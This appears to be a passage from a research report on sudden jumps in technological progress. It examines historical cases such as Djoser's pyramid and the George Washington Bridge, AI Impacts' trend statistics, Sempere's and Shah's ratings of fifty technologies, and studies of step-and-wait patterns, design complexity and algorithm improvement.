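The figure is based on very few data points, and Grace wondered whether the ziggurat's height was right, since the temple on top looks about as tall as the platform. If the whole structure was 26 metres high, the same method gives a jump of about 1,800 years. The size of the jump is therefore very uncertain, but it remains large.

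Djoser's builders formed his pyramid by stacking six mastabas, the flat-topped tombs that Egyptians already built. But it was among the first colossal stone structures in Egypt, and the evidence doesn't show whether masons could have built one a few centuries earlier. The state's ability to feed and organise so many workers may have mattered as much as the masons' knowledge.

Height was probably not a neglected metric. The World Economic Forum (2019) describes the ziggurat as visible from afar and a symbol of its city's power, and TechCentral's *The making of the modern skyscraper* (2016) says tall structures were historically the preserve of rulers, religions and empires. Djoser's time seems to have lacked rival builders, since very few rulers can have commanded enough labour to compete.

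Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, and the last, the Great Pyramid, reached 146.5 metres. The World Economic Forum credits the pharaoh Sneferu with three large pyramids, whose designs reflect both engineering failures and advances. One of them, at Meidum, was about a thousand years ahead of the trend, though Grace did not judge that jump robust because it is unclear what trend to expect after Djoser's pyramid. Nobody built anything taller than the Great Pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, or more than 20 percent taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

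### The George Washington Bridge

A bridge's span is the distance between two neighbouring supports. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,501 feet. The previous record was 1,850 feet, and the record had been rising by about 12 feet a year since 1826, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* counts the bridge as a jump of 132 years of progress. The past trend is hard to define because it is neither straight nor exponential, but the bridge was still a jump under every straight-line trend AI Impacts tried.

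The span suited its particular site. Planners had considered a road bridge across the lower Hudson River as early as 1906, and Bridges & Tunnels' *George Washington Bridge* reports that they thought the candidate sites suitable only for suspension bridges. The Port of New York Authority, founded in 1921, had to serve a large city's traffic. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes the engineer Othmar Ammann's 1924 design, which had a tower close to each shore and about 3,500 feet between the towers.

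It also depended on new engineering. Suspension bridges usually needed deep, stiff decks to keep wind and traffic from bending them too far. Ammann relied on deflection theory, which holds that a longer deck can be less stiff for its length because its own weight steadies it. According to an account Grace cites, this assumption was unconfirmed when Ammann used it. His deck was 12 feet thick, while the usual proportions would have made it nearly 60 feet. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge* says his more flexible design saved nearly \$10 million.

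This makes the bridge a poor example of Korzekwa's pattern. Someone with enough money might have built a heavier bridge of the same span, but no source shows that it would have stood up or been worth the price. Builders had also spent a century lengthening suspension bridges, so low investment is an unlikely explanation. The Golden Gate Bridge then reached 4,200 feet in 1937, a jump of only 19 years, so no long pause followed.

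The competition among arch bridges was much closer. New York's Bayonne Bridge, also opened in 1931, became the world's longest arch, 2 feet longer than the Sydney Harbour Bridge, according to American Scientist's *New and Future Bridges*. Two groups were building arches of nearly the same length, so losing either one would hardly have changed the record. In suspension bridges, by contrast, nobody else was close to 3,500 feet in 1931.

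### Can these cases separate the three conditions?

The evidence on effort is mostly indirect, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Event | Interest in the metric | Earlier spending | Builders at that scale | Feasible earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Probably strong among rulers | Apparently little | Very few states | Unknown |
| Great Eastern | Navies wanted size; Brunel wanted range | Heavy on ships, little on giant ones | Several yards might have managed it; one tried | Probably for 10 to 15 years |
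| Paris Gun | Little in the height of shells | Heavy on artillery | A few wartime powers; one tried | Possibly |
| George Washington Bridge | Strong at sites that needed a long span | Heavy for a century | Several; one had a project of this size | Doubtful at an acceptable cost |

Only the Paris Gun is a clear case of neglect. The Royal Navy had good reasons to want bigger ships, which were harder to sink and carried more guns, but its record for ship size rose slowly for two hundred years. AI Impacts notes that cost sometimes kept later navies from building ships as large as they technically could. Cost can therefore keep a metric below what is feasible even when people care about it.

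Low prior spending fits the Djoser case best, and it fits the other three only if their fields are defined narrowly. Armies had spent enormous sums on guns by 1918, but presumably little on guns that could reach 75 miles. Someone defining the fields in advance would naturally have chosen ships, artillery and long bridges, and would have found heavy spending in all three.

The shortage of builders looks more promising as a predictor, but only if it means that few organisations are attempting something similar. Several organisations could perhaps have paid for a giant ship or a very long gun, yet in each case only one was trying. The number of organisations attempting something similar would therefore have been a better indicator than the number able to build, which would have made ships and bridges look fairly crowded. But only one organisation is trying in a great many fields where no sharp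 break occurs, too.

No case has just one of the three conditions. Djoser appears to combine few builders with low spending, and the Paris Gun combines neglect with a lone builder. The bridge has none of them in a strong form and made the smallest jump of the four. That might suggest that the conditions add up, but a jump measured in years of progress also depends on how slowly the old record was rising. The pyramid's jump is far larger than the others in years of progress, but not as a multiple of the old record. The Great Eastern was about 6 times the old record, Djoser's pyramid 4.8 times, the Paris Gun 2.5 times and the bridge 1.9 times.

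In three of the four cases, the size of the project depended on the distance to Australia, the distance to Paris or the width of the Hudson, and not on the old record. A builder who wants to be the largest needs to beat the record by only a little, as at Bayonne, while one who needs enough coal for a voyage to Australia may have to go far past it. These cases resemble the threshold cases, except that the threshold comes from the builder's purpose, which would explain why metrics that nobody is trying to raise can jump.

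### Neglect also keeps records still

Most neglected metrics are not jumping at any given time. The lack of interest that leaves room for a jump can also leave a record unbroken for centuries. Someone who predicted, in each century after the Great Pyramid was built, that a taller structure would follow would have been wrong nearly forty times in a row. Sempere mentions the Thalamegos, an Egyptian vessel of about 200 BC with a recorded length of 115 metres, which no European ship clearly surpassed until the 1850s. The gun altitude record set in 1966 has stood for sixty years.

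By Grace's count, even trends that contained a large robust jump averaged only about one every 500 years. She selected these trends after the fact, so a forecaster watching an ordinary neglected metric should expect fewer.

Long pauses also make later jumps easier to exaggerate, because jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Some of the apparent link between neglect and jumps therefore comes from the way jumps are measured. Rouen Cathedral took the record for freestanding structures still standing in 1876 by less than 4 metres, but AI Impacts measured a jump of 307 years because the record had hardly risen for so long. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest one standing. Grace did not count the 10,000-year jump as robust.

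### Signs an observer could have seen

The best warning of a jump was usually the project itself, which began years before it was finished. Brunel sketched his ship in 1852, workers laid the keel in 1854, and the ship was launched in 1858. Ammann designed his bridge seven years before it opened. In an illustrated account of its construction, Syken quotes a Popular Science article from February 1929 that announced a 3,500-foot span for 1932. Anyone who read the article could have predicted the size of the jump almost exactly, and its date to within a year.

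Such warnings come late, and plans often slip. People discussed a Hudson bridge for eighteen years before Ammann's design. The company behind the Great Eastern ran out of money, and the ship lay unfinished for about a year until another company bought it. A fair estimate of how well announcements predict records would need a count of the giant ships, towers and bridges that nobody finished, but AI Impacts' collection covers only records that were set.

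A patron can be identified earlier but is weaker evidence of the outcome. In 1850, Brunel's two previous steamships were good evidence that he might build a third, much larger one. The Port Authority's founding in 1921 made a Hudson bridge more likely, but it didn't favor any particular design. After Djoser, a new pharaoh with the same ambitions would have been a reason to expect another record, and for about a century that expectation would have been correct.

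It takes engineering knowledge to estimate the slack in a record, which is the gap between the best object built and the best that current methods allow. Russell could do this for ships, and when he checked Brunel's plan in the early 1850s, he calculated that a ship displacing 20,000 tons would need 8,500 horsepower to reach 14 knots, which he thought possible. Bridge engineers had a harder task because the slack in their record depended on whether deflection theory was right.

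Outsiders had the least warning of the Paris Gun, because the German army had good reason to keep it secret. A French artillery officer in 1917 could have calculated how high a shell would have to fly to reach Paris from behind the German lines. It would have been much harder to guess that anyone would build a gun that wore out a barrel every 65 shots and delivered only 7 kilograms of explosive per shell.

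## Comparing many trends: which kinds of metric jumped

Case histories can show how a jump happened, but not whether its supposed cause was just as common in trends that didn't jump. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump and 18 had none, so the two groups can be roughly compared. The 88 jumps came from only 63 events, because one event can break several records at once.

### Product features against everything else

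AI Impacts labelled each metric by what it describes (a basic physical quantity, a product, a whole industry or society at large) and by how closely it measures what the activity is meant to achieve. The second set of labels includes features, performance proxies and value proxies. Value proxies, such as the real price of books, also take cost into account.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Trends with a large jump | Large jumps |
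|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 11 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The share of trends with any jump differs less: 81 percent for product features (13 of 16) and 32 percent for the rest (7 of 22).

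None of the six performance proxies had a large jump. Six trends picked at random from the 38 would all lack one about 4 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive. It also depends on leaving out two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, which each looked more than a thousand years ahead of the trend in cotton ginned per worker per day, a performance proxy. AI Impacts didn't count them because the apparent jumps could easily reflect ignorance of other early gins. The three value proxies had no jumps either, but Grace warned that they were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed some.

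### How many independent cases there are

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a gap this wide would arise by chance. It takes the 20 trends that jumped as given and works out how often 16 trends drawn at random from the 38 would include at least 13 of them:

$$p = \sum_{k=13}^{16} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{18}{16-k}}{\binom{38}{16}} \approx 0.003$$

The answer is about three times in a thousand if the trends are independent, but many are not. Four of the product features are height records for structures: the tallest ever, the tallest freestanding one ever, the tallest freestanding one still standing, and the tallest building. AI Impacts found five to eight jumps in each. Thirteen structures account for all 25 jumps, including four from the Empire State Building.

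Another four product features measure ship size. Two track the Royal Navy's largest ships, by tonnage and by displacement, and two compare the Great Eastern with those ships. Fourteen ships account for the 21 jumps in these four series. Together, ships and structures account for 46 of the 88 jumps, or 52 percent. Three more series measure speed across the Atlantic for passengers, messages and military payloads. Ten events account for the 16 jumps in those series.

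The project's own figures for jumps in Royal Navy displacement differ slightly. Its spreadsheet and Grace both give eight, but the AI Impacts page on ship size gives six. The total of 88 includes all eight. Using six would lower the share of jumps from ships and structures, but only to 51 percent.

The choice of curve matters more. All 19 Royal Navy jumps disappear when measured against the hyperbola that fits the naval data. Only 11 of the 16 product features would then count as having jumped, and the p-value from Fisher's test would rise to about 0.03.

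A stricter test counts each overlapping group as one case, which reduces the 16 product features to eight. Five of the eight jumped: ship size, structure height, Atlantic crossing speed, bridge span and altitude. The table gives the probabilities before and after merging.

| Jumps counted | Product features | Other metrics | Probability | Product features, merged | Probability, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
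| Any | 13 of 16 | 7 of 22 | 0.003 | 5 of 8 | 0.14 |
| Large | 11 of 16 | 4 of 22 | 0.002 | 5 of 8 | 0.03 |
| Large and robust | 10 of 16 | 2 of 22 | 0.0007 | 5 of 8 | 0.007 |

After merging, the evidence is weak for jumps of any size. It stays fairly strong for large robust jumps, because only two of the other 22 metrics, the power of explosives and the temperature of superconductors, had one. Some of those 22 also overlap, since three measure particle accelerators and two measure how far physicists can slow down light. Merging these too gives probabilities of about 0.2 for any jump and 0.01 for a large robust one.

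Merging features by area nearly removes the difference between product features and technical ones. The eight technical features cover only five areas, and four of those had a jump. Grace had already noticed that product trends had about four times as many jumps as technical trends but were less than twice as likely to have any. A new physical mechanism should show up most directly in basic physical quantities, but these were not especially prone to jump.

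### How the trends were chosen

Even the merged figures overstate the evidence, because Grace looked for patterns after collecting the data. Someone who sorts 38 trends in enough ways will find a striking contrast by chance. Grace also found more than five jumps per trend in the size of objects, compared with about two on average, and many jumps in the speed of Atlantic crossings. Both patterns come largely from the series already counted as product features, so they are not separate evidence.

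Choosing trends that looked likely to jump may also have skewed the comparison. Grace pointed out that two kinds of metric might jump equally often while outsiders notice the jumps in one kind more easily. For example, a gigantic ship is easy to notice, but few people would notice a sudden fall in the total burden of treating a disease. Product features may also be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find.

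When choosing metrics, AI Impacts left out those that hardly anyone cares about, which probably makes neglect look less important than it is. It also meant to avoid metrics very close to ones already known to jump, but it measured the height of structures in four ways.

The trends also cover very different lengths of time, and a trend watched for longer has more chances to jump. The structure records go back about 12,000 years, while the image recognition series had only two years of earlier data.

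### Slow trends jump more easily

A jump's size in years depends on how fast the metric was already improving. The Royal Navy's tonnage record doubled about every 163 years, so a ship only 4 percent larger than the trend predicted was ten years ahead. The Britannia of 1762 counts as a jump although it was only 3 percent larger than the previous record holder. After optical fibre arrived, the product of bandwidth and distance doubled every two years, so a ten-year jump would have required a system 32 times better than the trend predicted.

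This could explain much of the contrast between product features and other metrics, even if their progress is equally uneven. Similarly, if heavy spending makes a metric improve quickly, that alone makes a jump of ten years' progress harder. A forecaster who cares about years of progress can still use the pattern, but someone who wants to know whether effort makes progress more even would have to compare the sizes of successive steps, for example in doublings. Grace suggested studying the distribution of step sizes, including small ones, and left it for later work.

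### Features and neglected metrics

The contrast between features and performance proxies is at best indirect evidence about neglect. AI Impacts defines a feature by its distance from the purpose of most related work. People probably put less effort into things that aren't the main purpose, but the definition doesn't mention effort, and a metric's distance from that purpose often doesn't match how much effort it gets.

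The totals for each kind of metric imply that Atlantic passenger speed counts as a product feature, presumably because passengers also care about cost, comfort and safety. Yet shipping lines, and later pilots, competed hard over the crossing. Bridge span got attention too. Among the product features that jumped, altitude is the clearest case of a record broken by people who wanted something else.

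Trade-offs could explain why features jumped more than performance proxies, even if people put equal effort into both. A builder can improve one feature a lot by giving up others, as the German army did with the Paris Gun. A metric that captures the whole purpose would reflect those losses, so it would improve less.

Near the end of her 2020 update, Grace asked whether trends are less likely to jump when more effort goes more directly into raising them, and listed this as something the project might study later. She also left open how often a new kind of technology causes a jump.

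The project's spreadsheet has columns for a guess at the effort directed at each metric, whether a spike in effort caused the jump, and whether a fundamentally new approach did. But the spreadsheet only covers jumps, so even a complete set of scores would leave out the 18 trends without one and could not show whether effort prevents jumps. A proper test would score the effort behind all 38 trends, ideally by someone who had not seen the graphs.

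### Irregular pasts and earlier jumps

A forecaster can see the shape of a trend's past without knowing anything about budgets. At each data point, the researchers judged whether progress so far looked more like a straight line or an exponential. Grace reports that ten trends looked linear at some points and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. The 20 trends that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to have a jump. Another seven trends, most with too little data to show a shape, had no jumps.

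If ten of the 20 consistent trends jumped, the probability of such a gap by chance is about 0.006, but this result depends on the same overlapping series. The size of each jump shows whether the researchers used a straight line or an exponential to calculate it. The method changes from one jump to another in ten trends: the four series for the height of structures, the two for Royal Navy ships, the three for speed across the Atlantic, and the altitude record.

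The ten irregular trends therefore cover only four areas. After merging, with the Great Eastern's two series counted under ship size, the comparison is four of four against eight of 18. The probability is about 0.07, which is weak evidence for a pattern noticed after the fact.

Jumps can also cause irregularity. When a record jumps, the old curve often stops fitting, and researchers have to choose another. Each series of structure heights that includes the Pyramid of Djoser had only three heights before it, too few to show much of a shape, so the pyramid probably helped to make these series look irregular.

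An irregular past can still be a sign of later jumps. For example, the trend in transatlantic message speed had already changed shape before the 1858 telegraph cable. But forecasters can be less sure where an irregular trend is going, so a later jump is less surprising and, by definition, less likely to count as robust.

Earlier jumps are also a mixed predictor of later ones. According to AI Impacts, 20 of the 38 trends (53 percent) had a jump, and 14 of those 20 (70 percent) had another. The order reverses for robust jumps, which occurred in 16 of the 38 trends (42 percent) but recurred in only four of those 16 (25 percent). Second jumps have less time to occur, so the comparison is biased against them. Even so, one robust jump did not appear to make another especially likely.

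The date doesn't predict jumps any better. Most of the jumps came after 1800, but there are also much more data for that period. Grace saw no obvious increase in the rate of jumps since then, and seven of the nine events behind robust jumps after 1900 had happened by 1960.

Large robust jumps are rare but too important to ignore. AI Impacts found that, on average, they made up only 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend but contributed 14 percent of its total progress. In trends with at least one such jump, they contributed 38 percent.

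### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts began with technologies that people suspected of jumping. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) instead rated 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. Wikipedia's editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they made the list, so it should be closer to a random sample. It includes aviation, nuclear weapons, condoms, roller coasters and portable gas stoves.

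Sempere judged that 19 of the technologies plausibly had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies. One of the 12, the transistor, was only a "maybe".

These ratings are much less precise than measurements of jumps. Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and used his judgement, without calculating years of progress. He noted in the database that he knew little about several of the fields, including chromatography and bladed weapons. He also thought that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many.

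The ratings also use different kinds of metric. The jump for petroleum is the industry's growth from about 1850, for cars it is the speed of production under Ford, and for aluminium it is a fall in price. Sempere recorded the jump as coming at the beginning of the technology in three of the 12 cases: nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA). AI Impacts doesn't count first appearances, so it could include such a case only by finding an older record that the new technology broke, as it did for explosives.

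Sempere guessed that a closer investigation with stricter standards would find a third of his big jumps to be large and robust, which would be four of the 50, or 8 percent. He also thought that requiring jumps to be "robust" excluded real ones with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the European printing press.

A small overlap between the two projects provides a check on Sempere's guess of one third. According to one of its researchers, AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as big jumps and one as a possible medium jump. AI Impacts found jumps in three, all large and robust. This suggests that the guess was reasonable, but eight cases are too few to say much, and they were probably easier than the rest because AI Impacts had picked them as promising.

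Sempere suspected that broad fields would produce more jumps simply because they contain more technologies, and then divided his list into 21 broad fields and 29 narrower ones. Five of the broad fields and seven of the narrower ones had a big jump, or 24 percent of each group. Medium jumps occurred in 29 percent of the broad fields and 10 percent of the narrower ones. This comparison does not test Hanson's argument that broad metrics are smoother, because a broad field can contain a very narrow metric that jumps.

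Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to have a big jump. He left out printing, whose jump came centuries before the others, and counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which implies roughly a 1 percent chance of a jump each year. But this rate applies only to technologies that have a big jump at some point, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which those are.

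### Shah's reading of the twelve big jumps

Sempere brought up his list in a discussion where Rohin Shah had used 1 in 20 as an illustrative starting frequency for sudden effects. Shah thought 24 percent was reasonable for a big jump at some time in a field's history, but much too high for a jump at one particular moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI. He also expected jumps to be rarer where people had already put in more effort, because they would have used up the easy gains. He then went through the 12 cases, but said he knew little about most of them and could be completely wrong about many details.

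| Technology | What may have jumped | Shah's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power | New physics, with huge effort |
| Spaceflight | Start of the space race | New physics, with huge effort |
| Aviation | The Wright brothers' flight | A first appearance in a small field |
| Polymerase chain reaction | Copying of DNA | Probably a first appearance, with almost nobody trying before |
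| Printing | Gutenberg's press | A jump, partly because few people worked on the process |
| Cars | Speed of production | Unsurprising, with little earlier effort |
| Petroleum | Growth from about 1850 | Unclear, but nobody was trying to raise petroleum use itself |
| Radar | Wartime development | More effort brought more progress |
| Rockets | Engine efficiency, among others | Possibly a jump in something people cared about |
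| Aluminium | Price | Probably a jump |
| Radio | Communication, then the price of sets | Frequent innovations and very fast progress |
| Transistors | The MOSFET | Apparently no jump |

Shah's argument about printing depends on the difference between producing something and improving how people produce it. He estimated that when the press arrived, Europeans were making about 50,000 manuscripts a year, which took about 25,000 person-years. Presumably, far less work went into finding better ways to copy. A large industry can therefore put little effort into improving a metric such as books made per worker.

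Sempere had instead suggested that printing jumped because the Chinese had already developed the technique for a much more difficult script, so it became far more efficient when Europeans applied it to the Latin alphabet. Another participant called this extremely unlikely, because European printing was an independent invention. Gutenberg's most important innovation, casting large quantities of type from a mould, had no Chinese precedent. Cheap paper from water-powered mills had also made printing a much bigger business in Europe. On this account, a new method and cheaper paper contributed to the jump, along with neglect.

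Car production is a simpler case. Cars had only recently become commercially viable, so Shah assumed that few people had tried to make them quickly before Ford. Petroleum also fits the neglect explanation, but in a less interesting way, because the quantity used can rise sharply whenever a better fuel replaces a worse one. Shah wanted to know whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances had jumped too.

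Rockets are the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that effort prevents jumps. Sempere noted that de Laval nozzles, which speed up exhaust gas by forcing it through a narrow throat, raised efficiency from 2 to 64 percent. Shah wanted to see the numbers and know how much people had cared, but thought they might have cared quite a lot. This would be a jump in a contested metric if many well-funded groups had been trying to raise efficiency at the time, but neither Sempere nor Shah established whether they had.

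Shah doubted that the transistor was a sharp break, because the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the existing kind. Its advantages came with decades of further work, and by the 1990s it was about a twentieth of the older transistor's size. He also thought radio looked like a series of frequent improvements. But he had some sympathy for critics of the double exponential curve AI Impacts had used for radio, and said he would never have chosen that shape before seeing the data.

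According to Shah, low effort helps to explain perhaps five of the 12 cases: aviation, the polymerase chain reaction, printing, car production and petroleum use. But he judged the effort behind each technology after Sempere had marked it as a jump, and he did not assess the 18 technologies that probably had no jump. Those 18 include portable gas stoves and roller coasters, which probably didn't attract many well-funded research groups. Without effort scores for the 18, we can't tell whether five out of 12 is an unusually high or low share of neglected technologies.

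### Whether a jump in spending counts

Sempere and Shah disagreed about what jumps are supposed to show, and so they interpreted radar differently. Sempere knew that engineers had built successively better versions during the Second World War. He still counted a jump, because massive state funding had made progress unusually fast and because the German submarine campaign became much less effective once the Allies deployed radar. Shah thought radar fitted his view of smooth progress, since more effort had produced more progress.

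In an earlier discussion of Sempere's list, participants had the same disagreement about language models. The one who wanted to separate jumps in spending from jumps in technology estimated how big a jump a sudden budget increase could cause in AI. In 2020 the largest projects cost about \$100 million, and a secret American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost \$1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. But the computing power used in the largest AI projects was growing so fast that such an effort would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, which would not have counted as even a moderate jump. In a field whose spending had hardly grown for decades, the same increase could put a project centuries ahead.

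If a wartime budget doubles a metric's rate of progress, a forecast that extended the past trend is wrong, just as it would be if a new mechanism had caused the jump. Excluding jumps caused by spending would also remove the best evidence for the idea that low prior investment leads to jumps. But knowing which cause was responsible helps a forecaster decide whether to look at planned budgets or at the physics. Sempere's ratings don't separate the two causes, so his 24 percent can't be used to estimate how often either one produces a jump.

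Another critic thought the distinction between smooth and sudden progress was nearly useless. The critic argued that, with enough archival work and hindsight, someone can always find a number that rose steadily before a famous breakthrough, but that it helps other people little if only a few specialists were watching that number. The critic proposed asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups that had to make decisions. Sempere answered that he had not hunted for smooth curves like that, and that if he had missed some jumps, 24 percent would be too low.

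### Hindsight

Shah thought many of the jumps that relied on new physics had been predictable, particularly nuclear weapons and spaceflight. He took this as a reason to expect no jump in AI, because he could not point to anything comparable there. But he admitted that hindsight might be misleading him. Nuclear weapons look predictable partly because everyone now knows which physics mattered.

The record partly supports him. Some experts foresaw the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile years ahead, but nobody could have foreseen the 1987 superconductor from accepted theory. But all three are known successes, so they can't show how often a promising new mechanism failed. To find out, someone would have to collect the predictions that physicists and engineers made in, say, 1940, including those about devices that never worked, and count how many were followed by a jump.

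## Statistical studies of technologies and of competition

AI Impacts and Sempere both looked for jumps. Other researchers have measured technological progress for different purposes, such as advising managers or forecasting records, and chose their samples without looking for famous breaks. Most of them studied steps, meaning single improvements of any size.

### Steps and waits in commercial products

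Ordinary commercial technologies improve quite irregularly. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracked 25 of them in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, the researchers recorded the best product on sale each year, judged by the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They had 804 years of data, counting each year of each technology separately.

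They then compared several forecasting methods, including some smooth curves such as the exponential behind Moore's law. Their own model, Step And Wait, keeps performance flat for a random time and then raises it by a random amount. They hid the last five years of every series and forecast them from the rest. The median error was 0.45 for the exponential and 0.20 for Step And Wait. Assuming no improvement for five years gave 0.24, which was better than any of the smooth curves.

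Step And Wait had a still lower error, 0.13, when Sood and colleagues added facts such as a technology's age and its number of rivals. But measured as a percentage of performance, this version's error was slightly larger than the error from assuming no change.

In this model, an average step contains as many years of progress as an average wait lasts, so an average step after an average wait is not a jump. To be ten years ahead of the trend, a step must contain ten extra years of progress. The last column below applies this rule to the average steps and waits that Sood and colleagues estimated.

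| Technology | Usual step (new performance ÷ old) | Usual wait (years) | Step needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1.12 | 19.7 | 1.18 |
| Gas discharge lamps | 1.31 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| LCD monitors | 1.65 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Optical memory | 3.6 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Magnetic memory | 1.42 | 1.3 | 23 |
| Optical fibre | 8.9 | 1.9 | about 1,000,000 |

An incandescent lamp would need to be only 18 percent better than the last one to be ten years ahead of trend, while an optical fibre would need to be about a million times better. Slow trends therefore jump more easily in this sample too, although nobody chose these technologies because they had jumped.

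A forecaster could have known some of the predictors of step size in advance. More recent technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them. Technologies that entered a market later than their rivals improved in smaller steps. Technologies with long past waits tended to take larger steps next, but the longer wait offsets at least part of the larger step, so long waits are a weaker warning of a jump than step size alone would suggest.

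The histories in this sample give little support to the idea that new physical mechanisms usually bring jumps in performance. Inkjet printers performed worse than any other kind of printer when they appeared, and became dominant later. LCD monitors overtook the older cathode-ray monitors in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001. Sood and Tellis, two of the same researchers, describe a sudden gain in a technology that was already on the market. Gas discharge lamps lost the lead to arc discharge lamps, barely improved for almost 20 years, and then improved enough to take it back.

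The 25 technologies come from only six markets, and those in the same market behaved alike, so the sample has fewer than 25 independent cases. Sood and colleagues had no data on research spending, so they could not test the investment condition. They also recorded only products on sale. If a technology improved in the laboratory for years before its first good product appeared, the series would show a large step that could look like a threshold capability. The data are not enough to tell how often this happened.

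### Designs whose parts depend on one another

Stalls and sudden gains may come from how a technology's parts affect one another. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost. A builder repeatedly picks a part at random and redesigns it, which gives that part and every part that depends on it a new random cost. The builder keeps the redesign only if the affected parts now cost less in total.

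Suppose a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every part now costs 0.1. Redesigning a part that affects nothing else succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the redesign also changes one other part, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens 2 percent of the time. With four parts involved, the chance is about 0.1 percent. In general, if $d$ parts change together and their present total cost $C$ is no more than 1, the chance of success is

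$$p = \frac{C^d}{d!}$$

Each success therefore makes the next one harder, and much harder when many parts are involved. If every redesign affects $d$ parts, the cost of the whole technology eventually falls as

$$c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $t$ is the number of attempts so far and $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single part (1 in the example). Halving the cost takes twice as many attempts in total when $d$ is 1, and sixteen times as many when $d$ is 4. The number of parts in the whole technology doesn't affect this long-run rate.

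Progress becomes uneven when some parts of a technology are harder to improve than others. A part can get cheaper when a builder redesigns either that part or another that affects it, and the easier redesign determines how fast its cost falls. The part whose cost falls most slowly becomes a bottleneck and eventually makes up nearly all of the total cost.

McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four parts were equally slow to improve, and total cost fell fairly steadily because their improvements averaged out. In another, one part improved much more slowly than the rest, so cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever that part improved.

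The same arithmetic gives the size of these drops. If a redesign of the bottleneck changes four parts, and the bottleneck accounts for nearly all of their cost, a successful redesign cuts the bottleneck's cost by about 80 percent on average. The other three parts become more expensive at first, but they are easier to improve, so builders soon find cheaper versions. Once the total cost is one-fifth as high, beating it takes 625 times as many attempts, so the stalls get longer.

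Such a drop may only return the technology to its long-run trend. It would look like a large jump compared with the rate during the stall, but might not look like a jump at all compared with the rate over the whole history.

Design complexity is a promising addition to the five conditions because engineers can often see it beforehand. They draw charts of which parts affect which, and McNerney and colleagues reproduce one for a car's 13-part brake system. A forecaster who found a single dominant bottleneck in such a chart would have reason to expect stalls and sudden gains, but could not tell when they would happen.

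However, McNerney and colleagues did not test the model against the history of real technologies. Such a test would need data on how many attempts people had made and how hard individual parts are to improve, and both are hard to measure. Builders in the model also search at random and ignore the current design. The results might be different if they tried small changes to the current design, as real engineers often do.

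The model also keeps the same design throughout, so it can't represent a new physical mechanism replacing an old one. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes a related criticism, that models of this kind omit the exchange between science and technology. It also describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolved towards set goals, and complex circuits could arise only after circuits of intermediate complexity. This fits Christiano's view that advances have predecessors. But Arthur and Polak did not track performance improvements, so their result doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that the predecessors may do very little of the same job.

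### Research spending and average speed

Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, compared three industries, and the one spending the most on research by 2004 had improved the slowest. In 1965, each had spent between \$125 million and \$150 million on research. In 2004, makers of integrated circuits spent \$28 billion, makers of turbines \$9 billion and drug companies \$51 billion. Circuits improved by about 35 percent a year and turbines by about 4 percent, while Magee put the improvement in drugs at less than 1 percent a year.

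Magee concluded that spending explained little of the difference, and thought competitive industries probably spend past the point where more money helps. Improvement can also cause spending, because better products bring in revenue that companies then spend on research. He thought a better explanation might be how easily engineers can divide a technology into parts and test them separately, which is close to the idea of design complexity.

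Three industries are a small sample, and the result concerns average speed, not jumps. It still weakens the simple effort model, in which a dollar buys the same progress whoever spends it. But it provides little evidence about low prior investment, because all three industries were spending billions by 2004.

### Algorithms and conceptual progress

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. A better one needs no new materials or factories, so algorithms are a good place to look for large steps in purely conceptual progress. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a group that solves the same problem, such as sorting a list.

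The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent steps with the smooth progress of computer hardware.

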